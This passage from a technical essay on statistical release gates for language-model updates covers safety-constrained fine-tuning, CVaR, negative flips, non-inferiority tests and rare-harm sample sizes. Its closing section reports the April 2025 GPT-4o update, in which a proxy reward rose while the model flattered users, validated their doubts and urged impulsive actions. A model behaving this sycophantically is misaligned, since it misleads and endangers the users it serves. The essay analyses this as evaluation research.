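| Harmful responses: reference | 35% | 55% | 79% |
| Harmful responses: plain fine-tuning | 64% | 68% | 89% |
| Harmful responses: with the constraint | 36% | 55% | 79% |
| Accuracy: reference | 17% | 25% | 18% |
| Accuracy: plain fine-tuning | 63% | 30% | 36% |
| Accuracy: with the constraint | 27% | 33% | 27% |

The constraint kept harmful responses at about the reference level on all three models, but it made Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy gain much smaller. Plain fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy by 46 points. Constrained fine-tuning raised it by only 10, to 27%, which was no better than the 28% the model had scored before the initial safety training. A rival method called SafeGrad reached 54% accuracy with 50% harmful responses, so a developer who cared about both could reasonably prefer it. The constraint reduced accuracy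 much less on the other two tasks. On sentiment, for example, it cut this model's harmful responses from 55% to 34% and lowered accuracy from 97% to 96%.

Poisoned data explain only part of the accuracy lost under the constraint. When harmful examples made up 5% of the data instead of half, the constraint still lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 67% to 40%, and it reduced harmful responses from 47% to 39%.

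The stated share of violations, α, also had little effect on the outcome. In a set of trials on sentiment, harmful responses stayed between 30% and 32% as α rose from 1% to 20%, so a developer can't use α to predict how often the model will misbehave.

The constraint applies to a fixed set of prompts and responses, so it does not guarantee how the model will behave on new prompts. In one of the paper's experiments, a Qwen-3.5-4B reference produced by a different safety method, Antibody, responded harmfully to 20% of the test prompts. After constrained fine-tuning on sentiment, the model responded harmfully to 38%. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the probabilities of the fixed responses did not fully capture this reference's extra safety, and that it probably needed a tighter threshold. They propose scoring responses that the model itself generates. A developer who wanted a guarantee would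 still have to test the finished model on new prompts.

### Conditional value at risk

A limit on the share of bad cases doesn't account for how bad they are. If the 5% of prompts in the two-valued example lost 20 instead of 2, the share would still be 5%. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Laroche and colleagues used to compare their worst runs, does reflect severity. When higher scores are better, CVaR at level q is the average of the lowest fraction q of scores.

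If ten responses score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, CVaR at 20% is the average of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. An equivalent formula is easier to use in training:

CVaR = the maximum over t of [t − (average shortfall below t) / q].

A score's shortfall is t minus the score, or zero if the score is above t. At t = 2, only the lowest score falls short, by 1, so the average shortfall is 0.1 and the formula gives 2 − 0.1/0.2 = 1.5. A program can adjust t and the model together, without sorting the responses.

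*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained to maximise CVaR at different levels. Training keeps the usual reward and KL penalty but concentrates on the worst responses to each prompt. The main tests used a very small model with 70 million parameters. The table compares versions trained on the worst 10% of responses and on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training. Higher scores are better.

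| | Film reviews: worst 20% | Film reviews: worst 80% | Harmlessness: worst 20% | Harmlessness: worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |

On film reviews, where the score measured how positive the text sounded, training on the tail greatly improved the worst responses and seemed to make the broader average slightly worse. Results varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the small drop may be noise. On harmlessness, training on the tail improved both figures, so focusing on the worst cases doesn't always lower average quality. Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes the level q as an input, which performed nearly as well as models trained separately for each level.

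This kind of training takes the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. If a model answers 1% of prompts terribly every time and the rest well, those prompts get only 1% of the weight. To protect against such failures, a developer has to pool the responses to all prompts before finding the worst ones.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) pool the new model's responses and rank their costs from lowest to highest. They do the same for a reference model and compare the two lists position by position. The developer chooses a weight for each position. Equal weights give the average, and weights on the highest costs alone give CVaR. Training then requires the weighted costs to fall by a set amount.

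With a three-billion-parameter model, the CVaR version gave safe responses 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost, but it won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the worst cases, so which model is safer depends on whether we compare average or worst-case cost. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, a language model acting as judge preferred the CVaR version 29% of the time and Safe RLHF 25% of the time, and the rest were ties. That difference is too small to show a clear advantage on unfamiliar prompts.

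CVaR also makes mistakes in the data more harmful. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes that CVaR can multiply the weight of the worst cases by up to 1/q, or 20 when q is 5%. If someone has deliberately mislabelled a few responses as terrible, training will concentrate on them.

### Negative flips

Ranked lists of severity scores don't show whether the two models failed on the same prompts. If the incumbent gives a dangerous answer to one prompt and the candidate gives an equally dangerous answer to another, the two lists can be identical. To find out what the update broke, the developer has to compare the models prompt by prompt.

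A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a question about the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey.

We can tell little about the number of flips from accuracy alone, because the change in accuracy is the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers broken. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80 to 85 correct answers out of 100. It may have corrected five answers and broken none, or corrected all 20 of the old model's errors and broken 15 other answers.

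*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the total number of inputs, and *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied the measure to language tasks. Sheng and Lu instead divide by the number of inputs the old model got right, which gives a higher rate. In the extreme case above, the rate is 15% by the older definition and about 19% by theirs.

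Negative flips are common in real updates. Sheng and Lu studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the older models solved between 43 and 125 of the problems analyzed. Each newer model failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, which was at least 8% in every case. *MUSCLE* (2024) found rates above 60% in some earlier updates, and more flips when the overall gain was small.

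Some apparent flips are due only to chance. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, comparing two of its own sampled responses will show a negative flip, with the first right and the second wrong, 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time. Sheng and Lu avoid this by always taking each model's most probable next token, but users usually get sampled responses. A fairer measure would be the fall in the probability of a correct answer, which the developer can estimate by sampling each model several times.

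A developer who could predict negative flips could send the risky prompts to the old model and the rest to the new one. Sheng and Lu found no warning sign that worked best on every kind of task. The new model's confidence was the most useful sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while differences between the two models' probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and programming.

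### Declared change envelopes

*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) uses a measure that, unlike counting flips, doesn't require knowing the right answers. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect, such as medical questions, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can alter it later. These inputs form the declared change envelope. After training, the developer runs the old and updated models on ordinary traffic and counts every changed decision outside the envelope as leakage, whether the change is good or bad.

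Usama and Qadir fine-tuned several models for narrow purposes and compared their decisions on multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. The medical and legal updates used questions from those fields. The policy update taught the model to file science and technology news under business. The table gives the results for the two main models.

| Update | Decisions changed outside the envelope | Share of all changes that fell inside it | Net accuracy change outside | Answers outside that switched between right and wrong |
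|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 points | 7.7% |
| Legal, Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 points | 7.4% |
| Policy, Qwen2.5-7B | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 points | 18.0% |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 25.2% | +0.8 points | 12.6% |
| Legal, Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 22.3% | −0.5 points | 11.8% |
| Policy, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.5% | 7.6% | −11.0 points | 23.7% |

Across the medical, legal and policy updates, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared envelope. For the medical and legal updates, a developer who looked only at net accuracy would see almost no sign of the changes outside it. The legal update to Qwen, for example, corrected about 3.8% of the answers outside its envelope and broke about 3.6%, which left a net change of 0.2 points.

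The policy update did affect accuracy, because of an accident in the training data. Science and technology was always option D and business always option C, so the models partly learned to answer C instead of D on unrelated questions. Shuffling the options cut leakage from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen. Narrow training can have much worse side effects, including the broad misbehaviour known as emergent misalignment.

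Leakage closely tracked the KL divergence between the two models on inputs outside the envelope. Across 256 trained versions, the rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the versions identically. An inequality explains part of the relationship. If g is the gap between the incumbent's probabilities for its top two options, the decision can change only if the divergence on that input, with the incumbent's probabilities first, is at least g²/2. This minimum is 0.005 when the incumbent is split 55% to 45%, and 0.32 when it is split 90% to 10%.

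The average divergence doesn't determine leakage exactly. Among versions with average divergences between 0.01 and 0.03, leakage ranged from 1.4% to 5.2%. A developer can still use the divergence as an easy warning check before a full test, since calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

Usama and Qadir reduced leakage by adding a training penalty for departing from the incumbent's choices on a sample of unlabelled multiple-choice prompts. With this penalty, the Qwen policy update leaked 1.6% instead of 21.8% and still made the intended change. The medical update leaked 3.3% instead of 9.9%. However, on a larger set of medical questions, the penalised versions gained only 1.5 to 2.2 points, compared with 2.8 without the penalty.

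Leakage can be low overall even when one group of inputs is badly affected. One update taught the models 400 false facts. With the penalty, it changed only 5.3% of Qwen's decisions outside the envelope, but it changed about 90% of the answers to questions about other, related entities. Usama and Qadir recommend a separate certificate for each group of inputs that matters.

The method also doesn't yet work for ordinary conversation. Rerunning an unchanged model with its prompts grouped differently for processing introduced tiny numerical differences that changed the substance of 11% to 21% of its chat responses. With that much variation, the method couldn't show that an update's leakage was only a few per cent.

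### Forbidding every loss

Rejecting every update that makes even one answer worse would block nearly all useful updates. Suppose an update has a 0.5% chance of breaking the answer to each test prompt, independently of the others. On 1,000 prompts, the chance that it breaks none is 0.7%, however many answers it improves. All five updates that Sheng and Lu studied would have been rejected on the programming problems alone.

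If every change were banned, the incumbent would fail a test against its own earlier answers, because regrouping the prompts changed about 0.7% of Qwen's multiple-choice decisions. A limit on total change would also count intended changes. Even a policy update with no leakage would change about 2% of all decisions on purpose.

Researchers who tried to prevent negative flips ended up allowing some. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reports that earlier work set the permitted negative flip rate at zero or a small constant, then replaced this limit with a training term for imitating the old model. The GSM8K results for Qwen-3.5-4B show that a strict limit on losses can keep a model from learning most of what an update was meant to teach.

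This reply is convincing for ordinary prompts, where a slightly worse answer does little harm and the user can ask again. It is weaker for a short list of critical cases. A developer could reasonably reject any candidate that starts giving usable instructions for one of fifty dangerous requests, if the developer samples enough responses to distinguish a real change from chance. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* allows the set used to measure flips to be a collection of critical use cases like this one.

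### Choosing a unit

The choice of measure depends on how bad answers cause harm. An average is suitable when ten small losses do about as much harm as one loss ten times as large, unless the losses and gains fall on different people, since better English answers don't help someone who needs Welsh. A single detailed answer about weapons could outweigh any number of small improvements, which favours a limit on the worst cases. Customers who built software around particular answers will care most about negative flips.

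A developer could test these judgements against its past updates. For each update, it would calculate all the measures from the test data available at the time, then check which ones best predicted the complaints, withdrawals and serious incidents that followed. If the measures ranked the updates in nearly the same order, the developer could use the one that needs the least data. If the measures gave conflicting results, as the average and the CVaR did for Safe RLHF, it could use the later incidents to tell which one was the better predictor. The most serious harms are too rare to test this way, so the developer would need experts to judge how much damage the worst test responses could do.

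## How much evidence it takes to show that an update is not worse

After deciding what counts as worse, a developer has to decide how much evidence to require. Ruling out harm is much harder than failing to find it, because a small enough test will rarely find any. A developer who tries to rule it out with too few test prompts will usually keep the incumbent, even when the candidate is better.

### Three release gates

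Zhang and colleagues distinguish three gates, or conditions for release. Each uses the estimated gain Δ̂, its standard error σ, the tolerance ε, and z = 1.645 for an error level of 5%. The table shows how often each gate would release a candidate with a true loss of 0.20 when the tolerance is 0.05.

| Gate | Release if | Chance of release, σ = 0.10 | Chance of release, σ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
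| Acceptable estimate | Δ̂ ≥ −ε | 7% | 23% |
| No detected harm | Δ̂ + zσ ≥ −ε | 56% | 81% |
| Non-inferiority | Δ̂ − zσ ≥ −ε | 0.08% | 0.8% |

Under the no-detected-harm gate, the developer keeps the incumbent only if the test detects a loss beyond the tolerance. Noise therefore helps the candidate, and with enough of it this bad candidate would pass almost 95% of the time. The non-inferiority gate is the lower-bound test described earlier, L ≥ −ε. Noise lowers L, so a candidate needs a better estimate to pass, and this bad candidate can pass at most 5% of the time however noisy the test is. The acceptable-estimate gate does not adjust for noise, and at ε = 0 it is the expected-improvement rule applied to raw estimates.

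The no-detected-harm gate is useful for finding faults. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use it to check models compressed to make them cheaper to run. With an exact McNemar test, they compare the number of questions that only the original model got right with the number that only the compressed model got right. If compression did no harm, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either model, so a large excess in the original's favour is evidence of damage. On about 25,000 questions, the test flagged a compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B whose accuracy had fallen by 0.79 points (p = 0.00002).

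Passing this test is weaker evidence, and Kübler and colleagues warn that a model may still be slightly worse if it barely passes. One version of Llama-3.3 70B passed with an estimated loss of 0.20 points and a standard error of 0.13, which puts the 95% upper limit on its loss at about 0.41 points. It would therefore pass a non-inferiority test with a tolerance of 0.5 points but fail one with a tolerance of 0.3.

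A non-inferiority test protects users only if the developer sets the tolerance before seeing the results. *SafeStart* (2026) does this in a study of models that use less computation by activating fewer of their internal components. After freezing all settings, the researchers assembled 889 new harmful requests. They would call their method non-inferior only if the upper limit on the rise in harmful answers was below 3 percentage points, or about 27 requests. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) also uses a tolerance of 3 points, but reports that the researchers chose it after seeing the data. After a correction for multiple comparisons, two of the model sizes had p-values of 0.051, just missing the 5% level. A tolerance chosen after seeing the data can't support much of a conclusion, because almost any candidate will pass if the tolerance is wide enough.

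### Slices and searches

A developer who wants to guard every slice against regression can run a non-inferiority test on each and release the candidate only if it passes them all. Each test can use the full 5% error level, however many slices there are, as with the separate tests for harm and helpfulness described earlier.

Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 512 examples per slice and a tolerance of 0.02. Every score difference was either +0.2 or −0.2. The harmful candidate had a true loss of 0.022 on one slice and gained 0.08 on all the others, while the safe candidate gained 0.01 on every slice.

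| Share of trials in which the gate released the candidate | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful candidate, acceptable estimate | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Harmful candidate, no detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Harmful candidate, non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Safe candidate, non-inferiority | 96% | 69% | 24% |

The no-detected-harm gate became looser as the number of slices grew because it divided the 5% among them to limit false alarms. With 32 slices, stopping the release took much stronger evidence of harm on any one slice. The 99.7% is close to a worst case, though, because the loss was barely beyond the tolerance. With the same settings, a slice with a loss of 0.06 would pass only about 5% of the time.

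With 32 slices, the non-inferiority gate also wrongly rejected the safe candidate in about three quarters of the trials, because the candidate had to pass 32 tests and could fail any of them by chance. With 2,048 examples per slice, the candidate passed essentially every time. It also passed 96% of the time with 512 examples per slice when the slices shared the same random variation, because it then tended to pass or fail the tests together.

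Searching among candidates does require a correction. In another simulation, all 100 candidates were slightly beyond the tolerance. Testing them all on the same data at the 5% level and releasing any that passed put a bad model into service in 97.5% of trials. Testing each at 0.05% instead, which is 5% divided by 100, reduced this to 3.0%. A developer can still test at the full 5% level by first choosing a single candidate on separate data, as Thomas and colleagues do. The developer can also test several candidates at the 5% level in an order fixed in advance, stopping at the first failure. A bad candidate can then be released only if the first bad one in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

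### Ten refusals on real data

Zhang and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits was a slice, with a tolerance of 3 percentage points. The candidates were blends of an old network and a copy of it that had been trained further. In five runs the further training covered only the digits 0 to 4, and in five more it covered all ten.

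The gate rejected all ten candidates. In the second set of runs, four of the five candidates scored higher than the incumbent on separate images, so the gate probably rejected some real improvements.

The test had only 35 to 37 images of each digit. With 36 images, the bound that Zhang and colleagues used subtracts 0.41 from the observed gain, so a candidate would have had to improve by 38 points on every digit. No candidate can improve that much on an incumbent that is already right more than 90% of the time.

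Few of these candidates would have passed even with a more sensitive test. If a candidate broke 8% of the incumbent's answers and fixed none, the two networks would still have a 5% chance of giving the same answer on all 36 images of a digit. Ruling out a loss of 3 points takes 99 images of a digit, even if the networks agree on every one. The refusals show that the fallback works, but Zhang and colleagues have not yet shown that their procedure can approve a useful update to a language model.

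### Sample sizes

The number of examples a developer needs depends mostly on the margin γ, the distance between the candidate's true gain and −ε. For a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent, the margin equals the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues prove that the following number of examples per slice is enough:

n ≥ W²/(2γ²) · [√ln(1/δ) + √ln(K/β)]²

Here W is the width of the range of possible score differences, δ is the error level, K is the number of slices, and β is the accepted chance of refusing a candidate that has at least this margin on every slice. The power of the test is 1 − β.

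Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, so differences lie between −1 and 1 and W = 2. With a margin of 0.02, the first factor is 4/0.0008 = 5,000. With one slice, δ = 5% and 80% power, the second factor is (1.73 + 1.27)² = 9.0, so about 45,000 examples are enough. With 32 slices, the second factor rises to (1.73 + 2.25)² = 15.9, and the developer needs about 79,000 examples per slice, or 2.5 million in total.

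The margin affects the number of examples needed much more than the number of slices does. If the candidate is truly 2 points better than the incumbent and the tolerance is also 2 points, the margin doubles to 0.04 and about 11,000 examples are enough for one slice. Approving a large improvement therefore takes far fewer examples than approving a candidate that only matches the incumbent. Updates meant to leave most behaviour alone, such as a narrow safety fix, will be the hardest to approve.

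These figures are high because the bound allows for the most extreme distribution of scores. When models answer the same questions, many questions add nothing to the difference, because both models are right or both are wrong. Kübler and colleagues give typical figures for compressed models of about 50% accuracy, with about 10% of questions switching between right and wrong. The score difference then has a variance of about 0.10 per question, compared with 0.50 if each model answered its own separate set. Under a normal approximation, the number needed for one slice is

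n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · variance / γ²,

where 0.842 corresponds to 80% power.

| Examples needed per slice, margin 0.02 | 1 slice | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|
| Bound that uses only the range of scores | 45,000 | 79,000 |
| Normal approximation, separate questions for each model | 7,700 | 21,000 |
| Normal approximation, same questions for both models | 1,500 | 4,200 |

The 32-slice figures in the last two rows assume that the slices vary independently. Fine-tuning can change more answers than compression does. In the narrow updates that Usama and Qadir studied, 7% to 24% of answers outside the intended area switched between right and wrong. At those rates, one slice would require about 1,100 to 3,700 questions. That is feasible when the questions are graded automatically, but perhaps not when experts have to read the answers.

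Public benchmarks are often too small even for simpler comparisons. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked whether two leaderboards had enough questions to separate the models they ranked, with a 5% error level and 80% power. On one leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons had too few questions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, so did 4 of the 9 comparisons between neighbours in the top ten. The number rose to 6 when Kotawala allowed for similarities among questions on the same subject.

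Related questions carry less information than independent ones. If ten questions come from each document and their score differences have a correlation of 0.2, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many questions. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) derives sample sizes for non-inferiority tests on grouped data.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

A few thousand prompts can be enough to compare averages, but a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses will probably not appear in a test of that size. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The limit is the failure rate p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n. A test of 3,000 responses with no failures is therefore compatible with a failure rate of one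 in 1,000.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, with n as the subgroup's size. If a test of 3,000 prompts includes only 100 in Welsh, the limit for Welsh is 3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of a report of no harm should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. For example, a test of 3,000 polite requests reveals little about how a model responds to someone trying to get round its safeguards.

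A low failure rate can still mean many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At one failure in 1,000, a million similar requests would produce about 1,000 failures. The total also depends on what counts as a failure. In the paper's tests, a Gemma model gave almost no incoherent answers but failed to refuse 14% of the time, while 6% of GPT-OSS's answers were incoherent.

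*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any maximum number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. A stricter grader that also counts borderline answers can raise the measured rate enough to make a test useful, but the test then measures a broader kind of failure.

Comparing two models on a rare harm is even harder. Suppose the incumbent gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 responses, and the developer wants to rule out a doubling of that rate. If the candidate is equally safe and the two models' failures are unrelated, the developer needs about 124,000 responses from each model for 80% power. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate such probabilities, which could reduce that number considerably.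 Without such a method, a non-inferiority test on ordinary prompts provides little evidence about the rarest and most serious harms.

### Leaving out uninformative questions

Only questions on which the models differ affect the comparison, so a developer can save time by leaving out questions whose results rarely change. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, and dropped the questions that it always got right or always got wrong. This removed over 40% of the questions but kept 86% to 89% of those on which two compressed versions differed from the original.

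Dropping the questions that a model always got right is riskier when testing fine-tuning than when testing compression. Compression adds small errors throughout a model, so it mostly affects answers that were already uncertain. Fine-tuning can make a model forget something it always got right, and a test without those questions could miss this.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Finding out which answer is correct can cost more than running the models. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces this cost with a method called DISCERN. If two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so a label for that input can't affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on a share ρ of inputs, accuracy can't have fallen by more than ρ.

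DISCERN first runs both models on unlabelled inputs and calculates an upper limit on ρ. If the limit is below the tolerance, the developer can approve the update without labelling anything. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements, and DISCERN weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. Labelling stops when the upper limit on the loss falls below the tolerance or when the lower limit rises above zero, which indicates a regression. The limits allow for repeated checking, so the developer can look at the results after every label without raising the error rate.

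The number of labels DISCERN needs grows roughly in proportion to ρ²/ε², compared with ρ/ε² for labelling inputs at random. If the models disagree on 10% of inputs (ρ = 0.1), DISCERN needs about a tenth as many labels as random labelling. Balachandran also proves that no method with the same guarantee can do much better in general.

The experiments used 715 pairs of conventional classifiers and 70 pairs of language models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, which Balachandran had fine-tuned to classify text. The main results for the conventional classifiers, with a tolerance of 1 percentage point, were:

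- Of 1,672 audits of acceptable updates, 56% needed no labels.
- In 163 audits with more disagreement, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for random labelling.
- In a separate comparison on 29 pairs that disagreed on 1% to 20% of inputs, the medians were 70 and 2,098.
- DISCERN raised an alarm in 651 of 660 audits in which accuracy had fallen by at least 2 points, and never did so for an update that was no worse.

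The 56% depends on the mix of updates. Many were minor changes, such as rounding a model's weights or retraining it with a new random seed, that typically altered fewer than one answer in a thousand. The medical update that Usama and Qadir applied to Qwen changed 9.9% of decisions even outside medicine, so at a tolerance of 1 point, DISCERN could not have approved it without labels. Labelling only the disagreements would still have saved a lot of work.

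DISCERN's guarantee doesn't cover open-ended answers that a person or another model has to judge, and Balachandran didn't test any models trained with RLHF. Two assistants rarely word a long answer identically, so nearly every prompt would count as a disagreement and most of the saving would disappear. A developer could still use the method when a model chooses from a fixed set of options, such as which tool to call.

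DISCERN can also report on each slice separately. It then divides the error level among the slices, because each verdict has to be reliable on its own. Zhang and colleagues avoid this division by making a single decision about the whole model.

### Reusing the data that selected the incumbent

A developer often chooses the incumbent because it scored highest among several models on a fixed set of test items. The developer already has those scores, so testing an update on the same items requires running only the update. New items require running both models. With 256 responses, the developer can therefore make 256 comparisons on the old items but only 128 on new ones.

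Reusing the items usually biases the comparison toward caution, as Chen and Li (2026) point out in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*. The highest score in a group is usually partly luck, and here that score is the incumbent's, which makes the candidate's gain look smaller. In their experiments, reuse understated the gain by 1.1 to 1.8 points on average.

The gate is an exact McNemar test for improvement, which amounts to a non-inferiority test with zero tolerance. If the two models differ on 20 items, the candidate must be right on at least 15 of them to pass at the 5% level. A fair coin would do at least that well 2.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for a threshold of 14. Using the exact test matters when the models differ on few items. If they differ on only three and the candidate is right on all three, a common normal approximation would pass it, although a fair coin would produce that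 result 12.5% of the time.

Chen and Li prove that a developer can reuse the selection data and still have at most a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, even if the models tend to fail on the same items. The proof requires independent items, right-or-wrong scoring, and an incumbent chosen for the highest score on those items. The developer must also fix the plan for training the candidate before seeing the results. If the developer instead trains two candidates and uses the same items to pick one, the guarantee can fail, and in a constructed example the error rate rose to 5.3%.

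The test can also stop early. An item that the incumbent got right can't count in the candidate's favour, so a bad candidate will soon be unable to pass. For harmful updates in one experiment, stopping at that point would have avoided the need for 65% to 71% of the responses.

The benefit for accuracy is less clear. In the two main experiments, reuse gave results within 0.25 points of an equally expensive test on new items, slightly better in one and slightly worse in the other. Of 112 earlier updates, all improvements, 99 passed with reuse and 86 passed the test on new items.

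### Gated updating compared with always and never updating

Chen and Li also compared the accuracy of the models deployed under different rules. They made 48 updates to models that sort bank customers' queries and 64 to models that produce the correct forms of Finnish and Turkish words. They trained half the updates on balanced data. They trained a quarter on data that covered only part of the task, which made the models forget the rest, and a quarter on 64 examples repeated many times, which made them overfit.

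| Rule | Bank queries: average gain | Bank queries: harmful recipes accepted | Word forms: average gain | Word forms: harmful recipes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0 of 24 | 0 | 0 of 32 |
| Always update | −11.43 | 24 of 24 | +2.59 | 32 of 32 |
| Update if the estimated gain is positive | +5.87 | 0 of 24 | +5.23 | 4 of 32 |
| Update if the exact test passes | +5.37 | 0 of 24 | +4.51 | 1 of 32 |

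The exact test beat never updating by 5.37 and 4.51 points and always updating by 16.80 and 1.92 points. The 1.92-point difference was not statistically significant in a two-sided test after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.07). These results are good evidence for testing updates before release.

Always updating ignores the test results, so its outcomes are not evidence against the expected-improvement rule. Accepting any update with a positive estimate is much closer to that rule, and it produced a higher average than the exact test on both tasks. On bank queries, it accepted all 24 good updates and no bad ones. The exact test missed two good updates on bank queries and six on word forms.

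Accepting any positive estimate let through four updates with harmful recipes on word forms. Three of them lowered accuracy on fresh data, and the fourth, the only one the exact test also accepted, raised it. A perfect rule would have gained 5.27 points, so the three bad updates reduced the average gain over all 64 updates by at most about 0.04 points. The exact test would be the better rule only if a point of loss counted at least 15 times as much as a point of gain.

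Chen and Li object that accepting any positive estimate would release 33% to 50% of updates that make no real difference. Releasing such an update does no harm on average, as Feit and Berman argued about websites, unless replacing the model is itself costly.

The comparison also favoured lenient rules because most of the updates were easy to judge. The good ones added 10 to 12 points on average, and the harmful ones on bank queries lost about 35. A developer choosing among updates that change accuracy by a point or less would make more mistakes with any rule. The experiments also measured accuracy on two narrow tasks, where a gain on one item can reasonably offset a loss on another, but the same isn't true when the loss is a dangerous answer.

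### The missing field comparison

Companies that run A/B tests have compared release rules on their own past decisions. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) used 123 past tests at Netflix to estimate how much different rules would have improved the company's main business measure in total. A new rule would have increased that total improvement by an estimated 33%, and Netflix adopted it. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) used a prior estimated from one experimentation programme and found that the best p-value threshold was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In a simulation, requiring p < 0.05 lost up to nearly 80% of the possible gains.

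No developer seems to have published a similar comparison for language models. It would need a record of every candidate, including the rejected ones, with the test results the developer had when deciding whether to release it. Researchers could then apply each gate to the same records and measure the models it would have released. They would have to measure them on new prompts, because otherwise a lucky score that got a candidate through the gate would also make the gate look good.

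Such a replay would still leave out how each update affects the next. Each accepted candidate becomes the starting point for later ones, so a different rule would have led to candidates that were never trained. To compare the rules over a whole series of updates, a developer would have to maintain two lines of models that begin from the same model, one releasing any update with a positive estimated improvement and the other releasing only updates shown to be non-inferior.

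## Whether the measured score tracks what matters

Both rules use a proxy score, such as a reward model's output, an automatic grade or users' ratings. If the score rises while the model gets worse, a developer who follows either rule can release the worse model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out the update over 24 and 25 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, published on 29 April. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory, which carries information about a user between conversations. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

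OpenAI wrote in its fuller account of 2 May that, in its early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. In its first account, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
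|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Hands-on use, to judge how the model behaves in practice | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

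None of the release checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good figures than to the testers' vague objection.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

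OpenAI then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also decided that problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination could block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It planned an optional early trial for some updates and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

### Whether a 95% test would have stopped the update

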